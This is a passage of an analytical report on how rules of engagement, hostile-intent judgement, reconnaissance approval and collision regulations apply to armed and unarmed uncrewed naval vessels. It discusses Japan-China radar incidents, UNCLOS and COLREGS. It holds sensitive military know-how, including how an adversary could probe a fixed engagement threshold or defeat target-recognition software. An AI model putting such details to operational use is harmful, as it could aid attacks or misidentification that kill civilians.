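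During a crisis, however, nobody has declared the adversary hostile, so even a correct identification does not permit the USV to fire. It may fire only in self-defence, unless a higher authority has ordered a specific use of force.

Self-defence can mean much more than stopping an incoming attack. In May 2026 Iranian missiles, drones and small boats attacked three American destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM (2026), the US command for the Middle East, reported that its forces destroyed the incoming threats and also hit launch sites, command posts and surveillance sites in what it called self-defence strikes. A programmer told only that a vessel may act in self-defence would not know whether to let it strike command posts.

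Allies also differ on when self-defence permits force. Gaston (2017) quotes an investigator who called the American use of self-defence and hostile intent in Afghanistan "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. Most European states base self-defence on domestic law and read it more narrowly, which a British soldier told Gaston meant a much higher risk of troops being killed. Two allied navies could therefore buy the same USV and need different software to decide when it may shoot.

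### What officers look for

According to Cole and colleagues, a finding of hostile intent requires both the capability and the intention to attack. They list actions that may reveal hostile intent but warn that no checklist can establish it conclusively. The American rules contain the same warning, and the Pentagon blacked out most of the examples that follow it. The table compares what a machine could measure about the cues from Cole and colleagues with what it could easily miss.

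| Cue | What a machine could measure | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Closing to weapon range | Distance, course and speed, very precisely | Routine shadowing; a narrow strait |
| Adopting an attack profile | Similarity between a track and stored patterns | An exercise; a pilot who is off course |
| Aiming weapons | Movement of a gun or launcher, if the camera has a clear view | Maintenance; a drill; intimidation |
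| Illuminating with radar or a laser | Frequency and pulse pattern, if they match its library | A test of equipment; an attempt to find out what the USV will do |
| Passing on target data | That a transmission took place, but seldom its content | An ordinary position report |
| Laying mines | Objects going over the side | Fishing gear; research buoys |
| Ignoring warnings | That no reply came | A broken radio; another language; nobody aboard |

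Machines are good at assessing most of the factors in the middle column, which largely concern capability. Intention is harder to judge because the evidence for it often lies outside the encounter. An officer may interpret a ship's course and speed differently knowing that its captain always passes too close, that the two governments reached an agreement this morning, or that a ship of the same class fired on a neighbour last week.

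The same cues also apply to the armed USV. It is probably within missile range of the warships it follows, and it is passing on their positions. An adversary officer using the same list would therefore find two signs of hostile intent before the USV had done anything outside its orders. The handbook also lists fire-control radar both as a sign of hostile intent and as a way to test another party's intent.

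The other tests include questions, warnings, lights, noise and warning shots. A ship can also change course and speed to see whether the approaching vessel adjusts to keep its attack profile. An uncrewed vessel could do this well because it can turn away three times and record each response, and the delay doesn't endanger a crew as it could on a ship with 300 people aboard. These tests don't prove intention, but a boat that follows every turn is less likely to be a fishing boat heading home.

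### From a judgement to a number

Navies already use preset criteria to trigger a weapon automatically in one case. In automatic mode, the Phalanx fires at missiles that meet set parameters, including speed and altitude, as Schmitt and Thurnher noted in *Out of the Loop* (2013). These parameters are a usually reliable proxy for hostile intent because almost nothing harmless flies fast and low straight at a warship.

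For small boats, by contrast, suppose a navy programs an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) to treat a boat as hostile if it is within 1,000 yards, is moving faster than 25 knots, is heading within 10 degrees of the USV, and has not answered two radio warnings. Each condition is sensible. A boat moving at 30 knots would cover 1,000 yards in about a minute, so waiting much longer could be fatal to a crewed ship.

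A fishing boat racing for harbour with an injured man aboard would meet all four conditions if its radio were on another channel and the USV lay across its route. A watch officer might notice the nets on deck and the man waving, recall that the harbour is directly behind the USV, and move out of the way. The rule would account for none of this unless a programmer had thought of it. It could just as easily miss a real attack. In October 2000 two men brought a small boat alongside the destroyer USS Cole in Aden harbour without causing alarm and set off a bomb that killed 17 sailors. A rule based on speed would probably not have stopped them.

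Better sensors would reduce these errors but wouldn't remove the underlying problem that attacks are rare. Suppose one close approach in 1,000 is an attack, and the rule catches 99% of attackers and wrongly picks out 1% of harmless boats. Over 1,000 approaches, it would pick out about 11 boats, 10 of them harmless. These figures are invented, but any rare event gives a similar result. In a crisis, the share of attackers might rise overnight after a speech or a sinking elsewhere. The sensible threshold would then change, even though the vessel's sensors had detected nothing new.

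An adversary can also discover a fixed threshold by testing it. It could send boats at different speeds over several weeks, note when the USV sounds its warnings or trains a weapon, and then attack at a speed just below the threshold. It could also provoke the USV into firing on a harmless boat while a camera crew films. Officers' reactions can be predicted too, but less exactly, and officers can become suspicious of a boat that keeps testing them.

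There is still a decent case for thresholds. People under threat misjudge intent, sometimes badly, as the casualties in Afghanistan suggest. A fixed threshold isn't affected by fear, applies equally to every boat, and leaves a record of what the rule was. Setting one also requires someone to choose in advance how much risk to accept. As Schmitt and Thurnher point out, a person must still program the limits and decide where to use the weapon. But if a contractor's engineer picks 1,000 yards because it worked in trials, the engineer has written a rule of engagement that a commander should have approved.

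*Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a US Army colonel's paper for the Army War College, calls for both software rules and human judgement. Bell wants "clear, restrictive, and digitally encoded rules of engagement" for weapons that engage targets within limits an operator has set. He also insists that commanders cannot delegate to a machine their responsibility for judging whether an attack is lawful. As a warning, he cites "signature strikes", in which American drones attacked unidentified people because their behaviour matched a pattern associated with militants. He argues that they replaced positive identification with patterns of behaviour and made it harder to hold anyone accountable. A numerical test for hostile intent would have a similar effect at sea, with less human involvement, because people still decided on the drone strikes.

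Bell's two demands are compatible if the software mainly encodes limits and people mostly keep the power to give permission. ROE already contain many suitable limits. Sanremo's templates leave blanks for ranges, weapon types and nationalities, and a programmer could enter those values almost directly. The argument for this division is that a USV that wrongly applies a limit fails to fire, while one that wrongly applies a permission may kill a boat's crew. This argument is strongest when the USV is alone, because failing to fire can also lead to deaths if it is protecting a crewed ship.

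### May an uncrewed vessel kill to save itself?

Suppose a foreign patrol boat opens fire on an uncrewed surface vessel (USV). Nobody on the USV's side is in danger, but the USV's missiles could kill everyone on the patrol boat.

The American rules can be read as allowing the USV to fire back. A hostile act includes force against US forces and force that obstructs their mission, and the released text does not require a unit to have people aboard. On this reading, the officer responsible for the USV is its unit commander, wherever that officer is, and has the usual duty to defend it. The American test of proportionality would not necessarily prevent the USV from firing back, because it compares the force used with what is needed to end the threat and does not weigh the loss of an uncrewed vessel against 20 lives.

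A narrower view bases self-defence on protecting people. Cole and colleagues report that states accept deadly force against someone who poses an imminent threat to life, but their views on other circumstances "vary widely". Some national laws restrict deadly force in defence of property. The handbook therefore has separate rules for defending a unit and for protecting property, including property that is vital or essential to a mission. A state that regards its USV as equipment would need one of the property rules before anyone could lawfully kill to save the vessel, and the state's domestic law might forbid that rule.

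Whether a machine may use force in self-defence depends largely on why soldiers may defend themselves. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law), Corn criticises how the standing rules define self-defence. He treats service members as agents of the state, not as independent actors. If he is right, it hardly matters that a machine has no life to protect, because the authority to use force belongs to the state. But the state could then withhold that authority from a machine, and nobody could object that it was taking away an inherent right.

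As a middle course, the president or the secretary of defence can designate property as vital to national security if its theft or sabotage would seriously jeopardise a defence mission. The examples in the standing rules include nuclear weapons and sensitive codes. A USV carrying secret codes might qualify, while one with an ordinary radar and a camera probably would not. The advantage is that a senior official decides beforehand which machines may be defended with lethal force.

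Under the American rules on uncrewed satellites, any commander who controls a satellite may protect it passively, by moving it, turning it or switching it off. For anything more forceful, the rules direct commanders to favour local, temporary and reversible effects and to avoid actions that could escalate hostilities. A navy could similarly let its USVs flee, manoeuvre, sound warnings or erase their data without human authorisation, but require a person to authorise lethal force.

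The American definition of a hostile act does not depend on whether the vessel involved is a warship. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) examines the status of unmanned craft under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew. States may therefore dispute whether a USV is a warship, but it still belongs to a state even if it is not one.

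The permissive reading fits the American text, but the case for letting the USV kill without asking is weak. Captains may fire without permission because people could die while they wait for an answer. If the USV is alone, the only loss from waiting may be the USV itself. It could reasonably shoot down a missile or an uncrewed drone without asking, since that kills nobody directly. The argument changes if the patrol boat is heading for a crewed ship nearby, because unit self-defence extends to other US forces "in the vicinity". The controlling ship in the invented case is 200 nautical miles away, which is hard to call "in the vicinity".

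### Hold, tight and free

Air defence units already use a weapons control status to widen or narrow their permission to fire. On weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. On weapons tight, it may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile. On weapons free, it may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, argued in an opinion article for Blaze Media that the armed forces should govern autonomous weapons by these statuses. In his example, a weapon used against warships in the Taiwan Strait, in a declared conflict zone with little civilian traffic, could operate under tight or free. In central Tehran, the same weapon would be under hold, and a person would have to authorise each engagement. The commander who chose the status would be responsible for the results,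 as with a crewed missile battery.

The proposal has practical merits. Officers know the three terms, a commander can change the status with a short message, and investigators can find out who set it. Thibeau also recognises that the right degree of human control depends on the surroundings, which a single rule for all autonomous weapons would not account for.

But the statuses presuppose a trained person who applies them. The clearest example is weapons free, because a machine that followed the definition literally could attack an airliner or a fishing boat, neither of which is positively identified as friendly. A human crew has learned that the law protects civilians whatever the status, so it wouldn't attack them. The standing rules also contain guidance that the definition leaves out. They require unit commanders to train their people in when to use force in self-defence, and they list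 things to consider before firing at an aircraft: it may be in distress, hijacked, or carrying a defector who needs safe passage.

Weapons tight has a similar gap. A person can weigh conflicting evidence and become reasonably certain that a ship is hostile. Recognition software typically produces a score, so someone still has to set a threshold and decide whether 0.95 is enough. The score may also be less reliable in weather or for ship types missing from the training data.

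Commanders would probably choose weapons hold in a crisis because it seems safe. Thibeau describes it as requiring human authorisation for every engagement, but his definition also permits self-defence. If the USV has that exception, whether it fires without authorisation depends on how its software judges hostile intent, the task machines are least suited to. A navy that adopted his proposal would have to remove the exception for uncrewed vessels or limit it to incoming missiles and drones.

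Thibeau would allow the permissive statuses only where targets are easy to tell apart. That works reasonably well for open war in an empty sea, but less well in the Taiwan Strait, a busy shipping route in peacetime, unless the merchant ships have left. A commander needs to know whether they have gone, both before setting the status and for as long as it stays in force.

### When an update changes what the machine recognises

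Whatever status a commander sets, the enemy can try to defeat the software that identifies targets. Participants at a West Point symposium in May 2025 discussed an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* reports that the example led them to ask how quickly an army could update the software, perhaps within hours, and who must examine it before soldiers use it again.

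US policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. An authorised lawyer asks whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. The lawyer may also recommend limits on its use, extra training or particular ROE. In the Army, the National Security Law Division conducts these reviews for the Judge Advocate General, the service's top lawyer. If soldiers modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially alters its intended use or expected effects, the old legal opinion no longer holds and the division must review the weapon again. Directive 3000.09 separately requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon whose algorithms change substantially.

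It is unclear whether the tyre update is substantial. The weapon still attacks tanks, so its intended use has not changed, and a lawyer might conclude that the old opinion still applies. But its effects could change, because software that has learned to accept tyres as part of a tank's outline might begin to identify lorries loaded with tyres as tanks. The three legal questions would probably not reveal this, because they concern the weapon's general character. Engineers would have to test the new version on lorries as well as tanks to find out.

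The Lieber Institute article argues that the central office cannot keep up with changes at the pace seen in Ukraine. It suggests that lawyers in the field could carry out preliminary reviews, theatre commanders and their lawyers could approve some categories of change, or a fast-track board could use AI to sort the requests. Under one version, headquarters would review the basic system once and the theatre would review later modifications. This seems the most promising option, provided headquarters also defines which changes the theatre may approve. It would still be unclear when retraining counts as a substantial modification, which the article says the Army should settle.

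The same thing could happen at sea if an adversary hid missiles in shipping containers, as the armed USV does, and a navy retrained its software to treat containers on deck as a possible sign of a weapon. The update would help the USV spot disguised launchers, but it could also make thousands of merchant ships look more suspicious. The Army's regulation does not govern the Navy, which has its own reviewing lawyers, but the Pentagon-wide rules apply to both.

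A commander would not learn from legal review alone what a software update had changed. A commander who set weapons tight last week had some idea of what the software would identify as hostile. After the update, the same order may cover different ships. The officer who approves the new software therefore needs to tell everyone who has set a weapons status for it, and they need the chance to change that status or keep it before the vessel starts using the new version.

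## Who must approve an unarmed sensor, and when does sensing look like an attack?

A vessel that carries only cameras, radar and radio receivers cannot open fire, so Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it and a weapons control status gives its operators no guidance. It can still start a crisis. Its radar beam may look like preparation for an attack, and an adversary who recovers the vessel may learn what its owner was looking for. Armed forces therefore treat its mission as an intelligence operation, and they keep the rules for approving such operations largely secret.

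### How the United States approves sensitive reconnaissance

Reconnaissance over or near another state can cause a diplomatic incident if it goes wrong. The United States calls such missions sensitive reconnaissance, and it tightened control over them after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane in May 1960. By the late 1960s, field commanders proposed missions, a staff under the Joint Chiefs compiled them into a monthly schedule, and senior officials from several departments approved the schedule.

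The Joint Chiefs of Staff's declassified order *Very High Performance Drone Reconnaissance* (1969) shows how an uncrewed aircraft fitted into this system. It governed TAGBOARD, an unarmed photographic drone that a B-52 bomber released in the air. The drone could fly 3,600 nautical miles at more than three times the speed of sound. The Joint Chiefs wanted it for places where crewed flights might cause embarrassing incidents.

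Flights without a pilot still needed high-level approval. An interagency board approved the targets, the Defense Intelligence Agency forwarded them, and Strategic Air Command planned the route. The Joint Chiefs then had to obtain approval from an unnamed "higher authority", either for a month at a time or for a single mission. Before each launch, Strategic Air Command reported the route and timings and asked for authority to go ahead, so even a mission on an approved monthly list needed a second decision.

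After launch, officers had little left to decide. The drone steered itself, and the order describes no way to redirect it. An officer could blow it up if its instruments showed a fault. Otherwise, it ejected its camera for an aircraft to catch and then destroyed itself. It also destroyed itself if it sank below a set altitude. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected this to prevent anyone from recovering it intact. But the first drone sent over China, in November 1969, failed to turn back and flew on into the Soviet Union, where engineers studied the wreckage.

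Senior approval does not guarantee close scrutiny either. In January 1968 North Korea seized the USS Pueblo, a lightly armed American intelligence ship, killing one sailor and holding the other 82 crew members for 11 months. Navy planners had rated the risk as minimal, and the officials above them had approved the mission on that basis. It was one of hundreds on the schedule they were approving.

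No public document names the officials who approve such missions today, because the Pentagon's current instruction on them is classified. The rules probably cover uncrewed systems, since the Joint Chiefs issued the TAGBOARD order as an appendix to their general guidance on peacetime reconnaissance. But outsiders cannot tell whether a USV that follows foreign warships needs its own approval or comes under a standing one.

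The old procedure would be hard to apply to such a vessel. Planners expected two TAGBOARD missions a month, each along a fixed route that an official could inspect on a map. A USV that stays with a group of warships for weeks has no fixed route, and the US Navy expects to have thousands of small USVs. Senior officials could instead approve a class of missions and set a minimum distance from foreign ships, closed areas, permitted sensors and an expiry date.

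### Listening and emitting

Passive sensors, such as cameras, radio receivers and underwater microphones, collect light, radio waves or sound that is already there. Active sensors, such as radar and sonar, send out energy and measure what comes back.

An adversary can see a USV but cannot detect that it is listening. The weak point is the link the vessel uses to send back what it learns. It could store the recordings instead, but then anyone who seized the vessel would get them all.

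An active sensor reveals its presence by transmitting. A radar pulse weakens on its way to the target and again on its way back, so the target receives a much stronger signal than the radar does. A warship can therefore often detect a radar before the radar is close enough to detect the warship. It can also record the radar's frequency and pulse pattern, which help its navy to recognise that radar later and design jammers against it. An ordinary navigation radar reveals little, since almost every merchant ship has one and a USV needs it to avoid collisions. Armed forces reserve some radar modes for wartime, and a senior commander should decide whether to use one of those.

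Passive collection can still alarm people if the platform comes close. In June 2026, *Outrageously audacious! Japan actually simulated an attack on the Liaoning aircraft carrier* (Wang, 2026) relayed Chinese state television's claim that Japanese forces had moved unusually near a Chinese carrier group and practised attacks on it. The broadcaster said Chinese ships and aircraft went on heightened alert, with orders to respond rapidly if the situation escalated. Japan is also wary, and *Reconnaissance setup boosts carrier situational awareness* (Liang, 2026) reports that its fighters took off 442 times from April to September 2026 to meet Chinese and Russian military aircraft, nearly 70% more than a year earlier. Most of the Chinese aircraft that Japan reported around the carrier that October were reconnaissance planes.

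### Why a fire-control radar alarms its target

A search radar sweeps a wide area and gives rough positions for many objects. A fire-control radar keeps a narrow beam on one object and measures its range, direction and speed precisely enough to aim a gun or guide a missile. Navies usually use separate radars for the two jobs, so a crew whose receivers detect a fire-control beam knows that the other ship has taken one of the last steps before firing. If the ships are 3 kilometres apart, a missile flying just below the speed of sound would arrive about ten seconds after launch, so a captain who waits for the launch has almost no time to respond.

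Fighters are harder to interpret because the same radar searches for aircraft and guides missiles. The Aviationist's *Chinese J-15s 'Lock On' JASDF F-15s Near Okinawa* (2025) explains that older fighter radars had to switch from tracking several aircraft to tracking one, which set off an alarm in the target's cockpit. Newer radars steer several beams electronically and can guide a missile while they appear to be searching. The target's pilot may get no clear warning until the missile's own seeker switches on, seconds before impact.

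No rule binding all states classes a lock-on as hostile intent, although The Aviationist says that international rules of engagement do. Crews also lock on to practise or to intimidate. A USV programmed to treat every lock-on as an attack would sometimes fire on a ship that was only making a threat, and it could miss an attack by a modern fighter.

In April 2014 Pacific navies, including those of China and Japan, adopted a code for unplanned encounters at sea, as U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Navy Leaders Agree to Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (2014) reported. The code advises commanders not to aim fire-control radars at ships or aircraft they meet, but it is not legally binding.

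### The disputes of 2013 and 2025

Japan and China had argued over one such case the year before. Japan said that a Chinese frigate had directed a fire-control radar at the destroyer Yudachi in the East China Sea on 30 January 2013, and that another frigate had probably done the same to a Japanese helicopter on 19 January. China's defence ministry confirmed both encounters but said its ships had used only their normal observation radars, according to China Daily's *China DM refutes Japan's allegations on radar targeting* (2013). The ministry blamed Japan for following Chinese ships too closely.

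Beijing had said little for several days after Japan's announcement, and the Council on Foreign Relations noted speculation that the captain had acted without Beijing's authorisation. In March, according to the South China Morning Post's *China military officials admit radar lock on Japanese ship, says report*, the Japanese news agency Kyodo quoted unnamed senior Chinese officers who admitted the lock-on. They said the frigate's commander had made an "emergency decision" under the Chinese rules of engagement, without asking fleet command or naval headquarters. Statements from anonymous officers are weak evidence against an official denial, although these ones had little to gain by contradicting their own ministry. If they were right, the captain treated using the radar as a decision he could make himself, much as he might have treated self-defence.

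The second dispute involved aircraft. The Japan Ministry of Defense's *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025) reports that on 6 December 2025 J-15 fighters from the Chinese carrier Liaoning illuminated two Japanese F-15s with radar over the high seas south-east of Okinawa. They illuminated one for about three minutes and, two hours later, the other on and off for about 30 minutes. The Japan Ministry of Defense (2025) also said its pilots had not used their own radars against the Chinese aircraft. It acknowledged that a Chinese warship had announced flight training by radio, but said China had given no times or coordinates for the training area.

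China first accused Japan of harassing Chinese training, and its Foreign Ministry called Japan's complaint a false accusation in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on Japan's Accusation* (2025). A day later, another spokesman said that carrier aircraft of all countries commonly switch on search radar in training as a normal safety measure, according to Jiji Press's *China Claims Radar Lock-On Conducted for Search Purposes* (2025). After that, the two governments argued mainly about what the radar was for.

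In the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Remarks by Defense Minister against China's Claims on the Radar Incident* (2025), Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi replied that a pilot cannot clearly tell whether a fighter's radar is searching or aiming, and that nobody runs a safety search intermittently. The first point is sound, but it also means that the Japanese pilots could not have known the radar's purpose from the beam alone. The second depends on how long the gaps were, because a sweeping radar hits each aircraft only briefly on each pass. Japan's statements do not give their length.

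It is also unclear who authorised the illumination. In *What the J-15 Radar Illumination Incident Reveals About the Chinese Military's Culture*, Aita (2025), a former fighter pilot at the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, doubts that a pilot alone would have chosen to let Japan record the radar's signals, or that Xi Jinping ordered the illumination. Aita concludes that the decision fell in an ill-defined area between political direction and operational judgement, where a culture that rewards daring guides decisions. RIPS's *China's Radar Illumination and Information Releases as a Hybrid Warfare Operation* (2026) instead treats the illumination and the public statements as one operation, which would suggest approval at a higher level. Neither explanation is based on publicly available Chinese orders.

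The Japanese crews held their fire on each occasion. If the radar had been on an uncrewed vessel, they would have had even less information, because they could not have known whether an officer, software or a fault had switched it on. This uncertainty is a strong reason to require a person's approval before a USV points a fire-control radar at a foreign ship or aircraft in peacetime, whether or not the USV is armed.

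### Where collecting intelligence is lawful

Japan and China were also arguing about whose forces had a right to be where they were. At sea, that right depends largely on distance from the coast. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets states claim a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles. Foreign ships may cross it in innocent passage, which means without threatening the coastal state's peace, good order or security. Under the convention, passage is no longer innocent if a ship engages in any act aimed at collecting information to the prejudice of the coastal state's defence or security. In the territorial sea, submarines and other underwater vehicles must travel on the surface and show their flag. Aircraft have no right of innocent passage.

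The ban depends on why information is collected, so it covers passive listening as well as radar. This creates a problem for a USV, because the cameras and radar it needs to avoid collisions may also record a naval base. A careful commander would have the software switch off every sensor not needed for navigation, and stop storing images, before the vessel crosses the 12-mile line. Software can apply that limit reliably, except where states disagree about who owns the coast.

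The exclusive economic zone (EEZ) extends from the edge of the territorial sea to as far as 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state controls fishing, seabed resources and marine scientific research there, while other states keep the freedom to navigate and fly. The United States maintains that this freedom includes military surveys and intelligence collection. It points out that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea mentions research and surveys separately and requires consent only for research in the EEZ. China and a minority of other states hold that military surveys need the coastal state's permission, or that they breach the duties to use the sea peacefully and to have due regard for the coastal state's rights.

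China has a reasonable point about surveys, because scientists and submarine forces can use the same measurements of water temperature. Its objection to surveillance in general is weaker, and its own navy has acted inconsistently with it. In 2014 China sent an intelligence ship into the American EEZ off Hawaii to watch a naval exercise, and the United States accepted that the ship was entitled to be there.

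A reconnaissance mission can be legal and still be dangerous. In April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft was flying about 100 kilometres from China's Hainan Island, well outside the territorial sea, when a Chinese fighter flew too close and collided with it. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan. Aita attributes the collision to the fighter pilot's poor flying. The official who approves such a mission has to consider how the coastal state's forces are likely to behave, even if that state's legal objection is wrong.

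### When a sensor becomes part of an attack

During the Cold War, American sailors called the Soviet ships that followed their carriers "tattletales", because the ships' reports of the carriers' positions could have guided the first salvo of missiles. Modern data links allow a small USV to do the same job.

An admiral can decide where to send ships from a target's rough position, but a missile needs a position precise and recent enough for its seeker to find the target. A warship at 30 knots covers half a nautical mile a minute, so a ten-minute-old report may be wrong by five nautical miles. A navy that wants to fire on a distant sensor's data therefore needs a continuous feed. The US Navy tested such an arrangement in April 2021, when the destroyer USS John Finn hit a distant target with an SM-6 missile, using information from crewed and uncrewed platforms. The officer in charge said these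 platforms had located the target entirely with passive sensors, which emit no fire-control beam for a real target's warning receivers to detect.

In the invented case, the armed USV already reports the warships' positions to its controllers. Suppose someone ashore adds a missile battery to the list of recipients. The USV does not change course or switch anything on, but it is now part of a possible attack. The adversary cannot see the list, so it has reason to treat anything that keeps following its warships as a spotter.

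Approval to follow the warships should therefore not count as approval to aim at them. Connecting the feed to a weapon needs its own authorisation. In a crisis the theatre commander is the natural person to give it, because captains and console operators may not know what else is on the network. If the feed goes to another state, political leaders should decide. In 2022 American officials told reporters that their intelligence had helped Ukraine identify the Russian cruiser Moskva, which Ukrainian missiles then sank. The officials said they had not known of the plan to attack. To verify the target, the commander who fires needs to know how old the data are and which sensor produced them.

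Armed forces are trying to link any sensor to any weapon without delay. A separate approval for the link need not slow them in combat if the theatre commander gives it in advance, for named weapons and stated conditions such as an attack on a crewed ship. The sensor and weapon would stay disconnected until one of those conditions arose.

### What nobody can take back

Publishing evidence can permanently reveal a capability, just as switching on a secret radar can. Japan decided in 2013 not to publish its proof of the lock-on, according to Beijing Review (2013), a Chinese state magazine that took the decision as a sign of a weak case. Another plausible reason is that the data would have shown China what Japanese receivers can detect. The Chinese officers who spoke to Kyodo also urged Japan not to release the data.

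Captured data are just as hard to recover. The EP-3's crew tried to destroy their equipment and files before China took the aircraft, but did not finish. An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to do this, so its designers have to build in encryption and automatic erasure. Explosives like TAGBOARD's would be dangerous on a USV that fishermen might board. Automatic erasure is safer, although a false alarm would erase the mission's recordings.

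An alarmed opponent may not calm down when the sensing stops. By the time a USV's operator switches off the radar, the captain of the other ship may have sent the crew to battle stations, aimed his own radar and reported an attack to his government. The captain cannot tell whether the beam stopped because the operator changed his mind or because the USV had already collected the data it needed to aim.

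## What do the collision regulations require of an uncrewed naval vessel?

An uncrewed vessel near an adversary's warships has to avoid other ships every day, even if it never fires a weapon or aims a radar at anyone. The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS) govern how it does so. They apply to a naval vessel just as they apply to a tanker, whether or not anyone is aboard. They do not require a person to approve each turn, and in a close encounter a controller 200 nautical miles away would often respond too late, so software has to steer the vessel clear without waiting for approval. A navy needs a person mainly to decide when the vessel should keep its course and speed although the rules call for it to give way.

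### Which vessels the rules bind

Rule 1 applies COLREGS to "all vessels upon the high seas" and in connected waters that seagoing ships can navigate. In the text reproduced in Rubicon 3 Adventure's *International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (IRPCS)*, the rule mentions warships only to let governments prescribe extra lights, shapes and whistle signals for them, a clause that would be unnecessary if warships were exempt.

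The regulations define a vessel as any craft used, or capable of being used, for transport on water. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for the American sea services, argues that a USV fits this definition with nobody aboard because it can still carry things. This is convincing for a ship the size of Seahawk. Someone might dispute it for a two-metre drone that carries only its own sensors, but a navy would gain little by establishing that the drone is not a vessel, since other crews would still have to avoid it.

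COLREGS also make an allowance for a "vessel of special construction or purpose". For American ships, *33 C.F.R. § 81.1 Definitions* describes this as a vessel whose special function makes its arrangement relatively inflexible. An aircraft carrier is an example, because its mast stands to one side of the flight deck and its lights cannot go where the rules require. The allowance covers only lights, shapes and sound signals, and the vessel must still comply as closely as it can. A navy could use it for a low USV with a short mast, but it would not excuse the USV from keeping a look-out or giving way.

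The table sets out the rules that matter most when two vessels meet. The give-way vessel must keep clear, and the stand-on vessel should hold its course and speed.

| Rule | What it requires | Difficulty for a USV |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary good seamanship, including departing from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger | Software needs a test for when obeying has become the more dangerous choice |
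| 5 | A proper look-out at all times | Nobody aboard can see or hear |
| 8 | Action in ample time, large enough for the other vessel to notice easily | Software that minimises detours tends to make small turns |
| 13 | An overtaking vessel keeps clear until it is past | Software must remember how the encounter began |
| 14 | Two power-driven vessels meeting head-on both turn to starboard (right) | Near the boundary between head-on and crossing, the two vessels may classify the encounter differently |
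| 15 | When two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other to starboard gives way and avoids passing ahead | A small error in the measured angle can reverse the roles |
| 16 | The give-way vessel acts early and substantially | The rule gives no distance |
| 17 | The stand-on vessel holds on, may act once the other is evidently not giving way, and must act once the other cannot prevent a collision alone | Software has to assess what another crew is doing |
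| 18 | A power-driven vessel keeps clear of vessels that are fishing, sailing, out of control or restricted by their work | Cameras must recognise lights, shapes and fishing gear |

Rules 13 to 18 apply only when the vessels are in sight of one another. In fog there is no stand-on vessel, and both must slow down and navigate with caution.

A motor-driven USV normally has no special status under Rule 18. The U.S. Naval Institute article explains that a vessel is "not under command" only if something unexpected stops it from manoeuvring, and "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre" only if its work restricts its manoeuvring. The ordinary delay of remote control does not qualify a USV for either status. A USV could show the two red lights of a vessel not under command if its steering failed, but probably not if it had only lost its radio link and its software was still steering.

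### Can a camera keep a look-out?

Rule 5, as printed in *COLREG* (2026), requires a look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate". It does not specify where the person keeping the look-out must be.

The article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that remote staff cannot satisfy the look-out rule, because mariners have long understood a proper look-out to be a trained person on the vessel, helped by electronic equipment but not replaced by it. It cites *The Ariadne*, an 1872 case that called the look-out's duty one of the "highest importance", and a 1978 American appeal ruling that failing to post a look-out was negligent and a breach of statutory duty. It adds that a vessel must keep its look-out at all times, and satellite links are not reliable enough for that.

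The court rulings support this argument less than they first appear to, because they concerned crewed vessels whose officers could have posted a look-out and did not. The judges did not have to decide whether a person watching through good cameras and listening through microphones would satisfy Rule 5. The rule also states its purpose, a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision. A thermal camera may show an unlit boat at night that a sailor would miss, but an operator watching six vessels may not notice it either.

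The objection about links is stronger, because a USV that loses contact also loses its remote look-out. It then complies with Rule 5 only if software can count as a look-out, which the text does not settle. A navy that relies on remote staff therefore takes a legal risk each time the link fails, and the risk is greatest in crowded water, where a court would be least forgiving.

Governments have begun to accept remote watchkeeping for merchant ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, discussed it in May 2026 while finishing a code for autonomous vessels. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records that one delegation thought there was too little experience to treat a remote control centre as part of a ship's bridge. The working group nonetheless kept the wording that lets a ship's flag state do so. This suggests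 that many governments do not think Rule 5 requires a person on board, although a voluntary code cannot amend COLREGS.

### Can a ship without a crew be a warship?

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries external marks of its nationality, is under the command of a commissioned officer, and has a crew under armed forces discipline. A USV can easily meet the first two conditions, so the dispute is about the officer and the crew.

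On a strict reading, a ship with nobody aboard has no crew, and the diplomats who negotiated the convention in the 1970s had only crewed warships in mind. The broader reading relies on the definition's purpose. States adopted its main elements in 1907 to stop merchant ships from joining a war without a government clearly in control of them. A disciplined crew ashore under a commissioned officer achieves this just as well as one on board. The US Navy's 2022 legal handbook takes the broader view and states that neither the commanding officer nor the crew has to be on the ship.

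The broader reading is reasonable for a vessel with its own watch team, but it is harder to defend when one operator supervises 20 drones that mostly steer themselves, because it is hard to say in what sense that operator "mans" any of them.

Whether a USV counts as a warship makes no difference to its duty to avoid collisions, because COLREGS bind all vessels. A USV can also have immunity on the high seas without being a warship, because ships that a state owns and uses only for non-commercial government service are as immune from other states' jurisdiction as warships are. Warship status matters most in war, because the law of naval warfare largely reserves attacks and captures at sea for warships. A state that put missiles on a USV and failed to persuade others that the vessel was a warship would have trouble defending the legality of firing them.

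### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

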